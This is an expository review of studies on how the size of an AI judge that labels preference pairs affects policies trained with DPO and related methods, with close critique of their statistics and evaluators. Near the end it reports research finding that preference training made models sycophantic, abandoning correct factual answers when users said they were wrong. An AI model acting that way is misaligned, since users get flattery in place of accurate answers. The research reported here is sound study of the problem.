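No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Lee and colleagues' design, in which judges that differ only in size label the same pairs and people rate the final policies. Most recent work on judge size evaluates the labels but not the policies trained on them.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with labels generated during training by each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and the standard GPT-5. They mainly tested whether carefully chosen pairs work better than random ones, and found that they mostly didn't. Each GPT-5 model also rated the policy trained on its own labels, so the three win rates come from different evaluators and can't show which judge was best.

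Other results from the same study show how misleading a judge's own ratings can be. Oh and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to avoid harmful answers, using random pairs and two different reward models as judges. The policy trained with a weak, older reward model beat the SFT model 98% of the time by that judge's ratings, but its average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. With a much stronger 8-billion-parameter judge, the win rate was only 61%, but the benchmark average rose by 1.2 points. The two judges differ in family and training as well as size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

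*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* avoids this problem by using one evaluator for all the policies. The study used Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to write short stories, again with live judging and DPO. The evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit users' votes for stories. It compared snapshots of the policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

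1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so 100 points means 64%.

With judges that gave only a verdict, the five best snapshots of each 4-billion-parameter policy had an average rating of 1467 with the 4-billion judge, 1513 with the 8-billion judge and 1630 with the 14-billion judge. The 163-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 72% for the policy trained by the largest judge over the one trained by the smallest. A larger judge therefore helped even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The 4-billion policy trained by the 14-billion judge did almost as well as an 8-billion policy trained by the 4-billion judge, which reached 1645. A curve fitted to all the settings gave a gain of about 136 points for each doubling of the judge's size. The gain from 4 to 14 billion was only about 90 points per doubling, which suggests that increasing the judge's size helped more when the judge was small.

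The pattern was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Policies trained with these judges reached ratings of about 1326 with 4 billion parameters, 1488 with 8 billion and 1437 with 14 billion. The largest reasoning judge produced a slightly worse policy than the 4-billion judge that gave only a verdict, but the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the gap. Training the judge made a large difference even at a fixed size. In a separate set of ratings, the policy peaked at 476 with an untrained 4-billion judge that gave only verdicts, and at 961 with the trained version.

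Each result comes from a single training run, and no humans rated the stories. The choice of evaluator is a bigger problem, because the 32-billion model that rated the stories had also labeled the pairs used to train the judges. A larger judge can reproduce that model's preferences more closely, including the odd ones, and stories that fit those preferences then get higher ratings. The ratings show that larger judges transmit the 32-billion model's preferences more accurately, but people might not like the stories better. At the highest-rated point of the run with a 4-billion policy and a 4-billion verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

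## Can a judge with 125 million parameters match human labels?

A judge with 125 million parameters can match human labels on some tasks, at least when a reward model scores the results. Tao and Li trained policies on labels from a judge of this size, and those policies scored at least as well as policies trained on human labels. The judge was first trained on tens of thousands of human labels. The evidence that its labels were better than human labels is weak. In a 2026 retest, a judge of this size did about as well as people on chat answers but worse on summaries.

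### From human labels to judge labels

Tao and Li mainly used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers picked the more helpful and harmless of two answers. After removing long examples, they had about 100,000 pairs for training and 11,000 for testing. They randomly split the training pairs in half.

The judge was OPT-125M, the smallest of a family of open models that Meta released in 2022. After SFT and DPO on the first half of the data, it labeled pairs by the implied score described earlier,

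r(answer) = β × log(p/p₀)

where p and p₀ are its probabilities for an answer after and before DPO.

Suppose DPO has made one answer 1.5 times as likely as before and the other answer half as likely. With β at 0.1, the value used in the study, the scores are 0.04 and −0.07, so the first answer wins. β multiplies both scores by the same factor, so it never changes the label. Dividing by p₀ matters much more. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones because they contain more tokens, and this division removes most of that disadvantage.

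The judge then labeled the other 50,000 pairs. Tao and Li trained each policy with SFT on the answers the judge preferred, then with DPO on the pairs, so the judge's labels affected both stages. For comparison, they trained a policy of the same size on the same pairs with the original human labels. The OPT policies had 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, about 10 to 100 times as many as the judge. A gold reward model built on Mistral-7B scored the policies' answers to the test prompts.

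| Policy | Judge's labels | Human labels | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 | 0.21 |
| OPT 2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 | 0.20 |
| OPT 6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 | 0.46 |
| OPT 13B | 6.91 | 6.69 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 7B | 7.49 | 7.28 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.90 | 7.19 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2 7B | 8.52 | 8.20 | 0.32 |

Gold reward has no natural unit, but the scores can be compared with that of the untrained OPT 1.3B, which was about 2.2. Training on human labels raised that score by 2.4, and the judge's lead of 0.21 is about a tenth of that gain. Using the 2.7-billion-parameter policy instead of the 1.3-billion one raised the score by about 0.75.

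Tao and Li repeated the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, with 46,000 pairs in each half and a different gold reward model. All four OPT policies scored higher when trained on the judge's labels than on human labels, by 0.20 to 0.58.

### How solid is the lead?

The judge's labels came out ahead in all eleven comparisons, but the comparisons aren't independent. The seven chat policies share one split of the data and one set of judge labels, and the four summary policies share another of each. A lucky split would have raised every score in its group.

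Repeating the OPT 1.3B comparison over five other splits of the chat data gave averages of 4.81 for the judge's labels and 4.67 for human labels. Tao and Li report variances of 0.12 and 0.14 and call the result statistically stable. If those figures are variances, the standard error of the gap between the averages is about 0.23. If they are actually standard deviations, it is about 0.08. The gap is 0.14, less than two standard errors either way. The repeats therefore support the claim that the judge matched human labels for this policy, but not that it beat them.

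Another experiment by Tao and Li suggests that the noise is large. They varied the share of the data used to train the judge and used the rest for the policy.

| Share used to train the judge | Pairs left for the policy | Judge's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 93,750 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 1/8 | 87,500 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/4 | 75,000 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 1/2 | 50,000 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

The first two policies in the human column shared at least 81,250 pairs with identical labels, yet their scores differ by 0.37. This gap is larger than the judge's lead in five of the seven chat comparisons, and it is about what one would expect if the figures reported as variances really are variances.

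Even so, a policy trained on labels from a judge that had learned from only 6,250 human-labeled pairs was almost as good as the one trained on human labels. Using a judge this way could save developers a lot of human labeling, but it's unclear how much, because Tao and Li don't report how well a policy does when trained directly on those 6,250 pairs. In their even split, training the policy directly on the judge's half of the human labels would probably give a score near 4.63, because the two halves are random samples of the same data. The judge's labels would then add little to the human labels used to train it.

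GPT-4's ratings don't show the lead. For each of five policy models, Tao and Li had GPT-4 score both policies' answers to 100 test prompts from 1 to 10. No people rated the answers. The policy trained on the judge's labels won about half the time for every model, including Mistral 7B, where the gold reward model had given it a lead of 0.71. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points either way, so either policy could be modestly better.

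### The comparison with larger judges

Tao and Li also trained the OPT 1.3B policy on labels from three larger judges.

| Source of labels | How it was prepared | Policy's gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | Trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT 1.3B | Trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama-3 8B | Trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted only | 4.52 |
| People | – | 4.63 |

They conclude that the judge's size matters little, and that a small model trained for the task can be a better judge than a much larger one that relies on a prompt. The first three rows fit the first conclusion. Llama-3 8B has 64 times as many parameters as OPT 125M, but the policy trained on its labels scored only 0.07 higher. However, each score comes from a single policy, and the policies in the previous section's table differed by 0.37 for no clear reason, so a real benefit of 0.2 or 0.3 points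 could easily have gone unnoticed.

The GPT-4 row doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the other three judges were trained on 50,000 examples of these crowd workers' preferences on the same kinds of prompts. GPT-4 had only a written instruction, adapted from Lee and colleagues' work. Tao and Li don't mention showing it each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did to cancel position bias. A fair test of size would require training GPT-4 on the same pairs or giving all four models only a prompt. With only a prompt, OPT 125M would probably do little better than chance, since it was never trained to follow instructions.

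The choice of small judge also matters. Tao and Li repeated the experiment with two other tiny models, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M. For the OPT 1.3B policy, GPT-Neo's labels gave a score of 4.55 and Pythia's gave 4.87. OPT-125M's labels had beaten GPT-4's by 0.32, but GPT-Neo's beat them by only 0.03 and fell slightly short of human labels. For Mistral 7B, all three small judges' labels gave higher scores than the 7.19 from human labels, with 7.27 for GPT-Neo, 7.90 for OPT and 8.01 for Pythia.

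### Which pairs does the judge get wrong?

OPT-125M agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of the pairs it labeled. To find out why such a judge could train a good policy, Tao and Li trained OPT 1.3B on selected parts of its labels. They then ran matching tests using human labels with a random 39.4% reversed, the same share on which the judge disagreed with the human labels.

| Training labels | Agreement with people | Gold reward | Change from untrained model |
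|---|---|---|---|
| All human labels | 100% | 4.63 | +2.41 |
| All the judge's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 | +2.61 |
| Only pairs where the judge agreed with people | 100% | 4.78 | +2.56 |
| Only pairs where the judge contradicted people | 0% | 4.01 | +1.79 |
| Human labels with random errors | 60.6% | 3.91 | +1.69 |
| Only the pairs without random errors | 100% | 4.57 | +2.35 |
| Only the pairs with random errors | 0% | 1.53 | −0.69 |

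Random errors in the labels lowered the policy's score by 0.72 compared with clean human labels. The judge made just as many errors, but its labels did not lower the score. Labels with a 60.6% agreement rate can therefore train either a good policy or a clearly worse one.

The difference is clearest in the two runs with 0% agreement. Both used about 19,700 pairs, all labeled the opposite of the human choice, and they differed only in which pairs were used. The policy trained on pairs where the judge had contradicted the human label still gained 1.79, over two thirds of the full improvement. The policy trained on randomly chosen pairs with reversed labels ended up worse than the untrained model.

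Tao and Li explain this by noting that the judge mostly disagreed with people on close calls, where a wrong label does little harm. They scored the answers in the dataset with the gold reward model. Where the judge and the human agreed, the preferred answer averaged 5.93 and the other 3.66, a gap of 2.27. Where they disagreed, the judge's choice averaged 5.17 and the human's 5.53, a gap of only 0.36.

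Across all pairs, the human's choice outscored the other answer by an average of 1.52 and the judge's choice by 1.23, so the judge's labels kept about 80% of the quality difference in the human labels. If the judge had made the same number of errors at random, its labels would have kept only 21% of the difference, because reversed labels cancel correct ones (60.6% correct minus 39.4% reversed).

GPT-4's verdicts fit this explanation. Tao and Li took 100 pairs of answers where the judge agreed with people and 100 where it didn't, and asked GPT-4 ten times which answer in each pair was better. On average, GPT-4 gave its more frequent verdict 84% of the time on the first set and 66% on the second. Ten tosses of a fair coin average 62% by this measure, since one side usually comes up more than five times. GPT-4 was therefore not far from choosing at random on the pairs where the judge and people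 disagreed.

### How much comes from supervised fine-tuning?

Some of the 1.79 gain from contradicting people probably has nothing to do with preferences. An untrained OPT model has never learned to answer questions, and SFT on either answer in a pair will teach it the format. Even the answers that people rejected scored 4.23 on average, far above the untrained model's 2.2. A policy could therefore improve a lot even if it always imitated the rejected answer.

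Tao and Li don't give a score for SFT alone, so we can't tell how much of the total came from that step. They did test OPT 1.3B with DPO alone, and it scored 3.83 with the judge's labels and 3.77 with human labels. Adding SFT raised those scores by 1.01 and 0.86, which widened the judge's lead from 0.06 to 0.21. Most of that small lead therefore appeared only when the labels were also used to choose which answers the policy imitated. Each score comes from a single run, so the wider lead could also be due to chance.

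SFT can't explain the whole pattern, though. If the policy trained on random reversals also went through SFT first, as in the main experiment, then DPO must have left it worse than it was before SFT. Bad labels could therefore do damage in this setup. The judge's errors didn't do that damage because they fell on pairs where the order mattered little.

### Are the human labels the problem?

Tao and Li argue that the judge did well partly because the human labels were imperfect. When the judge and the human labels disagreed, the gold reward model scored the judge's choice higher 44.3% of the time. GPT-4 gave the judge's choice a similar win rate of 46%. They conclude that human labels are unreliable and that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgment.

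By the study's own measure, the human labels were right slightly more often. The gold reward model agreed with the human label on the other 55.7% of disputed pairs. Since disputed pairs were 39.4% of the total, the human labels matched the gold model on about 4 or 5 percentage points more of the whole dataset than the judge's labels did. The average quality gap was also larger for the human labels, 1.52 against 1.23. The policy trained on the human labels nevertheless scored slightly lower. One possible reason is noise in training. Another is that a small model's choices may follow simpler and more consistent rules than those of many crowd workers, which could make them easier for a policy to learn.

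The human labels here came from individual crowd workers choosing between two often mediocre answers. A small judge would have a harder time matching careful annotators who had time to check facts. The claim that a 125-million-parameter judge equals human feedback is therefore about labels like these, not human feedback in general.

### What a 7B gold reward model can detect

The strongest results depend on the gold reward model, which is fairly small by current standards. One of Tao and Li's examples shows its limits. A user asks why weight affects alcohol tolerance. The judge's preferred answer suggests that heavier people may have a lower tolerance, which is generally backwards. The human-preferred answer says that the body stores alcohol as fat, which is also wrong. The gold reward model gave the first answer 8.05 and the second 6.66, both above the dataset's average of 5.77 for human-preferred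 answers. It seems to have rewarded a careful tone and failed to penalize the factual errors.

The gold model may also share some of the judge's preferences. In the earlier vegetable example, both preferred an immediate answer over a question about what the user meant. They may also both prefer long answers. Tao and Li don't report the length of the policies' answers, and their instructions to GPT-4 asked it to consider the level of detail, so neither evaluator's results rule this out.

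The paper addresses such doubts by changing the gold reward model. With an alternative also built on Mistral 7B, the judge's labels led to higher scores than human labels for all four OPT policies, by margins of 0.59 to 0.96. With one built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model, the judge's labels did better for three of the four policies, while human labels were slightly ahead for the smallest, 0.31 to 0.30. So the result doesn't depend on one scoring model. But all three evaluators are models rather than people, and two of them start from the same base model and may share its biases.

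Tao and Li also considered whether a policy might pick up the judge's weaknesses. For each test prompt, they scored how close a model's answer was in meaning to the human-preferred one. The scores of the policy trained on the judge's labels tracked those of the policy trained on human labels (R² of 0.58) more closely than those of the judge itself (0.49). They take this as a sign that the policy does more than imitate the judge. But the policy was trained only on the judge's choices, not its writing. The two policies also had the same size and base model, so their answers would probably be more alike anyway.

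Tao and Li's findings conflict with earlier research by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who found a clear gap between strong models trained on a weak model's labels and those trained on human labels. Tao and Li reply that this work measured accuracy on simpler tasks, such as predicting which answer people preferred. They consider such accuracy a questionable measure because human preferences are noisy, and they prefer to score the answers that a policy writes. Their noise tests support that view, since labels with the same accuracy led to very different policies. However, their conclusion then depends on the quality of the model that scores the answers.

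### The 2026 retest

Afzali and colleagues ran the same comparison as a baseline for their own training method. They trained each judge on 30% of the human-labeled pairs, then trained policies on the other 70%, once with the judge's labels and once with the human labels. OPT-125M labeled the pairs for the OPT policies, and a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters labeled them for the Qwen2.5 policies. The figures show the percentage of cases in which a reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the SFT model's, so 50 means no improvement.

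| Policy | Chat: judge's labels | Chat: human labels | Summaries: judge's labels | Summaries: human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 66.7 | 71.5 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| OPT 2.7B | 58.5 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 62.8 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 57.5 |
| OPT 13B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 53.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 | 66.0 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
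| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.4 | 78.8 | 64.8 | 64.2 |

Labels from the 125-million-parameter judge did better than human labels in eight of the sixteen comparisons and worse in the other eight. On chat, they averaged 61.2, compared with 59.9 for human labels. Labels from the larger Qwen judge averaged within a point of human labels on both tasks.

On summaries, however, the 125-million-parameter judge's labels did worse than human labels for every policy. They averaged 50.0, against 55.2 for human labels, so training on them brought no overall improvement over SFT. This contradicts Tao and Li, whose judge won all four comparisons with the same dataset, judge model and evaluating reward model. The two studies differ in the details of training and in how they turn reward scores into a result, and neither explains the reversal. The pattern held when Afzali and colleagues replaced DPO with two variants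 of it. For OPT 13B, the judge's labels trailed human labels on summaries by 3.6 and 6.5 points, and led on chat by 4.6 and 1.7.

Afzali and colleagues also used OPT-125M to label preferences for training a policy from another family, Qwen2.5 14B. The policy scored 77.7 on chat when trained on the judge's labels and 78.8 when trained on human labels. Qwen2.5 14B is stronger than any of the OPT policies, so a tiny judge's labels can be useful for stronger policies too.

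On UltraFeedback, a third dataset, the original labels come from GPT-4's scores, although the comparison lists them as human. OPT 13B scored 63.4 when trained on OPT-125M's labels and 61.3 when trained on the original ones, so a small judge trained on GPT-4's preferences could apparently replace GPT-4 as the labeler. In a fourth test, the original labels came from Reddit users' votes on comments in four topics, including baking and philosophy. Policies trained on labels from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge averaged 55.8, and those trained on the vote-based labels averaged 53.9.

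Most of these gaps are too small to interpret one by one, because each policy's score comes from a single training run. When Afzali and colleagues scored the two OPT 13B chat policies on three separate parts of the test set, the standard deviations were about 4 points, not including variation between training runs. In another set of results for what appears to be the same setup, the chat score with human labels was 64.4 instead of 71.5 for OPT 1.3B, and 61.8 instead of 71.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. Those differences are larger than any gap in chat scores between policies trained on the judge's labels and those trained on human labels.

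The measure is also biased, because each policy started from an SFT model trained on the answers that its own label source preferred. If people chose better answers than the judge did, the policy trained on human labels had a stronger SFT model to beat, and its score understates its quality. GPT-4 preferred the OPT 13B chat policies to the SFT model only 44.6% of the time with the judge's labels and 43.9% with human labels. By GPT-4's ratings, then, the judge matched people only in that neither set of labels improved the policy over the SFT model.

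The judge's agreement rate is harder to explain. Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M with the same steps as Tao and Li, SFT followed by DPO, but their judge matched people on 52.1% of chat pairs, compared with 60.6% for Tao and Li's. It learned from about 21,000 labeled pairs instead of 50,000. The scoring may also have differed. Afzali and colleagues describe the judge in this test as picking the answer with the higher probability, without dividing by p₀. That would favor short answers, but they give the full formula elsewhere.

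If the judge in the chat comparison was really that close to guessing, the policies did about as well with nearly random labels as with human ones. The result may be due less to the small judge's skill than to how little the labels mattered in these runs. A better-trained judge gave a similar result. When Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M as an ordinary reward model, its agreement with people rose to 63.8%. In a separate set of runs with judges trained this way, the OPT 1.3B policy scored 65.9 with the judge's labels and 64.4 with human labels. Tao and Li had also tried this kind of judge, and it changed their policy's gold reward only from 4.84 to 4.86.

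## How do labels from small models compare with labels from GPT-4-class models?

Developers who want AI preference labels often choose between a small fine-tuned judge and a much larger prompted one, such as GPT-4. Swapping one very large judge for another has made little difference to the trained policy, but replacing a very small judge with a medium-sized one has made a big difference in at least one case. Tao and Li's comparison of a 125-million-parameter judge with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of size, because only the small judge was fine-tuned.

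### Five large judges, one set of answers

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested five possible judges for Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. They took 10,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many different models, and had each judge label the same answers. They then trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels and tested each policy on twelve benchmarks. The table gives the average score and the scores on the two benchmarks closest to everyday chat: IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers with the policy's.

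| Judge | Average of 12 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The best and worst averages are only 0.7 points apart. The two Llama judges come from the same release, and the larger one has almost six times as many parameters, but its labels gave an average only 0.6 points higher. Lambert and colleagues report one score per judge and no margin of error, so even the order of the five judges is uncertain. Other choices mattered more. For example, in a separate test on UltraFeedback, making three passes through the data instead of one lowered the average from 57.3 to 53.4.

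The average also understates the judge's effect, because several benchmarks test knowledge that preference training hardly changes. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam, were within half a point of each other. More than half of the gap between the models trained on GPT-4o's labels and Llama 3.1 70B's labels came from IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, where the model trained on the 70B judge's labels came last.

The bigger limitation is that the smallest open judge in the test has 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini may be smaller, but OpenAI hasn't published its size. The test suggests that a developer can replace GPT-4o with a large open model and lose little quality, but it doesn't show how well judges with 1 or 8 billion parameters would do.

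### From 0.4 billion to 8 billion parameters

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) includes a comparison at the small end of the range of judge sizes. Its training method, a variant of DPO, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so it doesn't need to refer back to the starting model. It also requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin, γ.

Their policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled five answers from the policy, had a judge score them, and paired the best with the worst. The first judge was PairRM, a ranking model with about 0.4 billion parameters. They later relabeled the data with ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for SimPO and ordinary DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical prompts with those of an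 older GPT-4, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Training | Judge | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
| SimPO | PairRM | 44.7 | 33.8 | 50.7 |
| SimPO | ArmoRM | 53.7 | 36.5 | 55.7 |
| DPO | PairRM | 40.3 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| DPO | ArmoRM | 48.2 | 35.2 | 54.5 |

Training on labels from the larger judge, ArmoRM, produced the better policy on all three benchmarks. Meng and colleagues tried nine preference-training methods in all, and every one did better with ArmoRM's labels. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 11.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 (median 7.0) and from 0.9 to 6.1 points on Arena-Hard (median 2.4). Both judges' labels made the policy worse at math, but the drop was smaller with ArmoRM's.

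The two judges differ in architecture and training data as well as size. Meng and colleagues also changed SimPO's settings for the new labels, raising β from its usual range of 2.0 to 2.5 up to 10, and γ from 0.5 to 1.5 up to 3. They kept the learning rate the same, but it turned out to matter as much as the judge. When they later halved it, the AlpacaEval 2 score with the new labels was 44.6, almost exactly what PairRM's labels had given at the full rate. The lower rate also preserved nearly all of the model's math ability. Some of the apparent gain from a better judge may therefore depend on the learning rate used to train on its labels.

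Still, settings or luck are unlikely to explain why nine methods improved together. The judge may have mattered more here than in the Tülu 3 test partly because all five answers to a prompt came from one model. Such answers tend to be close in quality, so finding the best one takes a more accurate judge.

An 8-billion-parameter judge can also produce gains that people notice. Meng and colleagues used one, ArmoRM, to label answers from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, then trained that model on the labels with SimPO. It rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, the highest rank of any model under 10 billion parameters in September 2024.

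### When is a strong judge worth having?

A model trained on GPT-4's preferences can improve because GPT-4 makes good choices, or because the model was first trained to imitate poor examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained several open base models in different ways, using prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had shared online.

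In the usual recipe, a model first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the model, and the model was then trained on GPT-4's preferences with DPO. This raised most models' win rates by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers, without any preference training, did as well or better for every base model. When the first stage already used GPT-4's answers, adding GPT-4's preferences brought little or no gain. The same pattern appeared with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

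The model that supplied the preference labels also rated the final policies, using the same prompt. This should have favored preference training, which makes the result more convincing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a strong judge helps mainly when it is better than the model that wrote the SFT answers.

A simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality illustrates one possible reason. A teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. Even with perfect labels based on the true ranking, preference training on pairs of the student's answers leaves the student well below the teacher, because the pairs contain almost no excellent answers to reinforce.

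The model being trained can also limit the quality of the result. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% when trained on preferences over its own answers and 47.6% when trained on preferences over answers from Mistral 7B, a stronger model. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, but Mistral stayed more than 20 points ahead.

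Sharma and colleagues show that a comparison between judges can depend on the SFT data. If SFT has already taught a policy to write like GPT-4, even GPT-4's preferences may add little, and a small judge could look equal to GPT-4 for that reason alone. They tested only GPT-4 and Claude as judges, so they don't show that a small judge would have done as well.

### A known quality gap in place of a judge

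Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used no judge. They generated answers to the same prompts with Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on these pairs and compared it with the official version, which was trained on GPT-4o's labels for answers from much stronger models.

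| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, labeled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best judge-free data matched GPT-4o's, even though the 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the preferred answers was no better overall than the policy. To test the labels alone, Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the same Qwen pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and changing the other labels did not improve the trained policy's average score, which was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size rule. GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (62.4 to 57.7), while the size rule's main advantage was apparently on AlpacaEval 2.

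It may seem odd that a policy can improve by preferring answers no better than its own. But DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, not from the preferred one alone. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to want more headings. (The experiment is also a warning about how far DPO can overshoot.)

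The size rule mislabels some pairs, but those errors can partly cancel out. Take a set of yes-or-no questions on which the stronger teacher is right 60% of the time and the weaker one 50%, with independent errors. Geng and colleagues analyze this kind of problem with the loss

loss = −[log p(stronger teacher's answer) − log p(weaker teacher's answer)]

where p is the student's probability. If the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. They disagree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or half, of the questions. On those, the stronger teacher is right 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, of the time. So 40% of the labels that matter are wrong, but on balance they still push the student toward the truth. This is also what a judge has to achieve, and here the teachers' known difference in quality does it for free.

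Whether the student actually improves depends on one more thing. Geng and colleagues prove that, in a simple classifier with enough parameters, it usually does when

(a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) − a₀ × overlap > 0

a_c, a_r and a₀ measure how closely the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student match the ideal classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers aligns with the student's mistakes. With many parameters, unrelated errors rarely line up, so the overlap is usually small. Training also has to stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

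To see how large the gap must be in practice, Geng and colleagues trained policies on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. This could explain the near-tie among the five Tülu 3 judges, since any of them could probably find pairs with a large enough gap. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse despite the gap, possibly because DPO was also pushing it away from answers better than its own.

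### What else the policy learns from the gap

The cancelling works only if the teachers' other differences are unsystematic. Two models usually differ in style as well as quality, and if one of them always wins, the policy can learn the style instead. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how often a rule based on a single feature, such as bullet points, would pick the preferred answer:

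accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

where p_c and p_r are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule "prefer bullet points" is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the gap in style stays the same. With many models and a judge, the model that likes bullet points sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the shortcut is less reliable.

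Curci and colleagues found that dropping the judge hurt performance much more than Geng and colleagues had found. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on four benchmarks when trained on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge. When the answers were regenerated with just one larger and one smaller model, it lost 0.1 points on average across several such model pairs. In data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length difference, but formatting still distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. On math problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could rank a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time.

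This doesn't prove that the judge made the difference, because the judged data also had more varied answers. Curci and colleagues tested variety separately by drawing answers from nine models and using the models' benchmark scores to decide which answer to prefer. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, but made no real difference for Mistral 7B. Gains were still well below those from judged data. The teachers, prompts and policies all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear why Geng and colleagues saw no such shortfall.

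A benchmark average can also miss unwanted habits. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions, then told them that their correct answers were wrong. Olmo 3 7B, another Allen Institute model, abandoned its correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Half of the pairs in its main DPO data were labeled by a size rule, which always preferred Qwen3 32B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's, and GPT-4.1 judged the other half. Training on the size-rule pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase seen with the full dataset.

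The cause seems to be that Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6-billion-parameter model. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the rate at which the policy gave in fell to 0.6%. They found no examples of this kind of giving in among the pairs themselves, so checking the answers one by one wouldn't have revealed the problem. A judge that picks from many models is less likely to keep favoring the one that gives in most, but the risk remains because larger models tend both to write better answers and to give in more.

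### Judges in recent open models

Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the judge for Tülu 3 for its convenience, price and speed as well as its narrow lead. The Allen Institute's next generation of models relied much less on a single judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, had no judge in its DPO stage. Each pair contained one answer from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model's answer was always preferred. One reason for the change was that the older method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time showed their reasoning.

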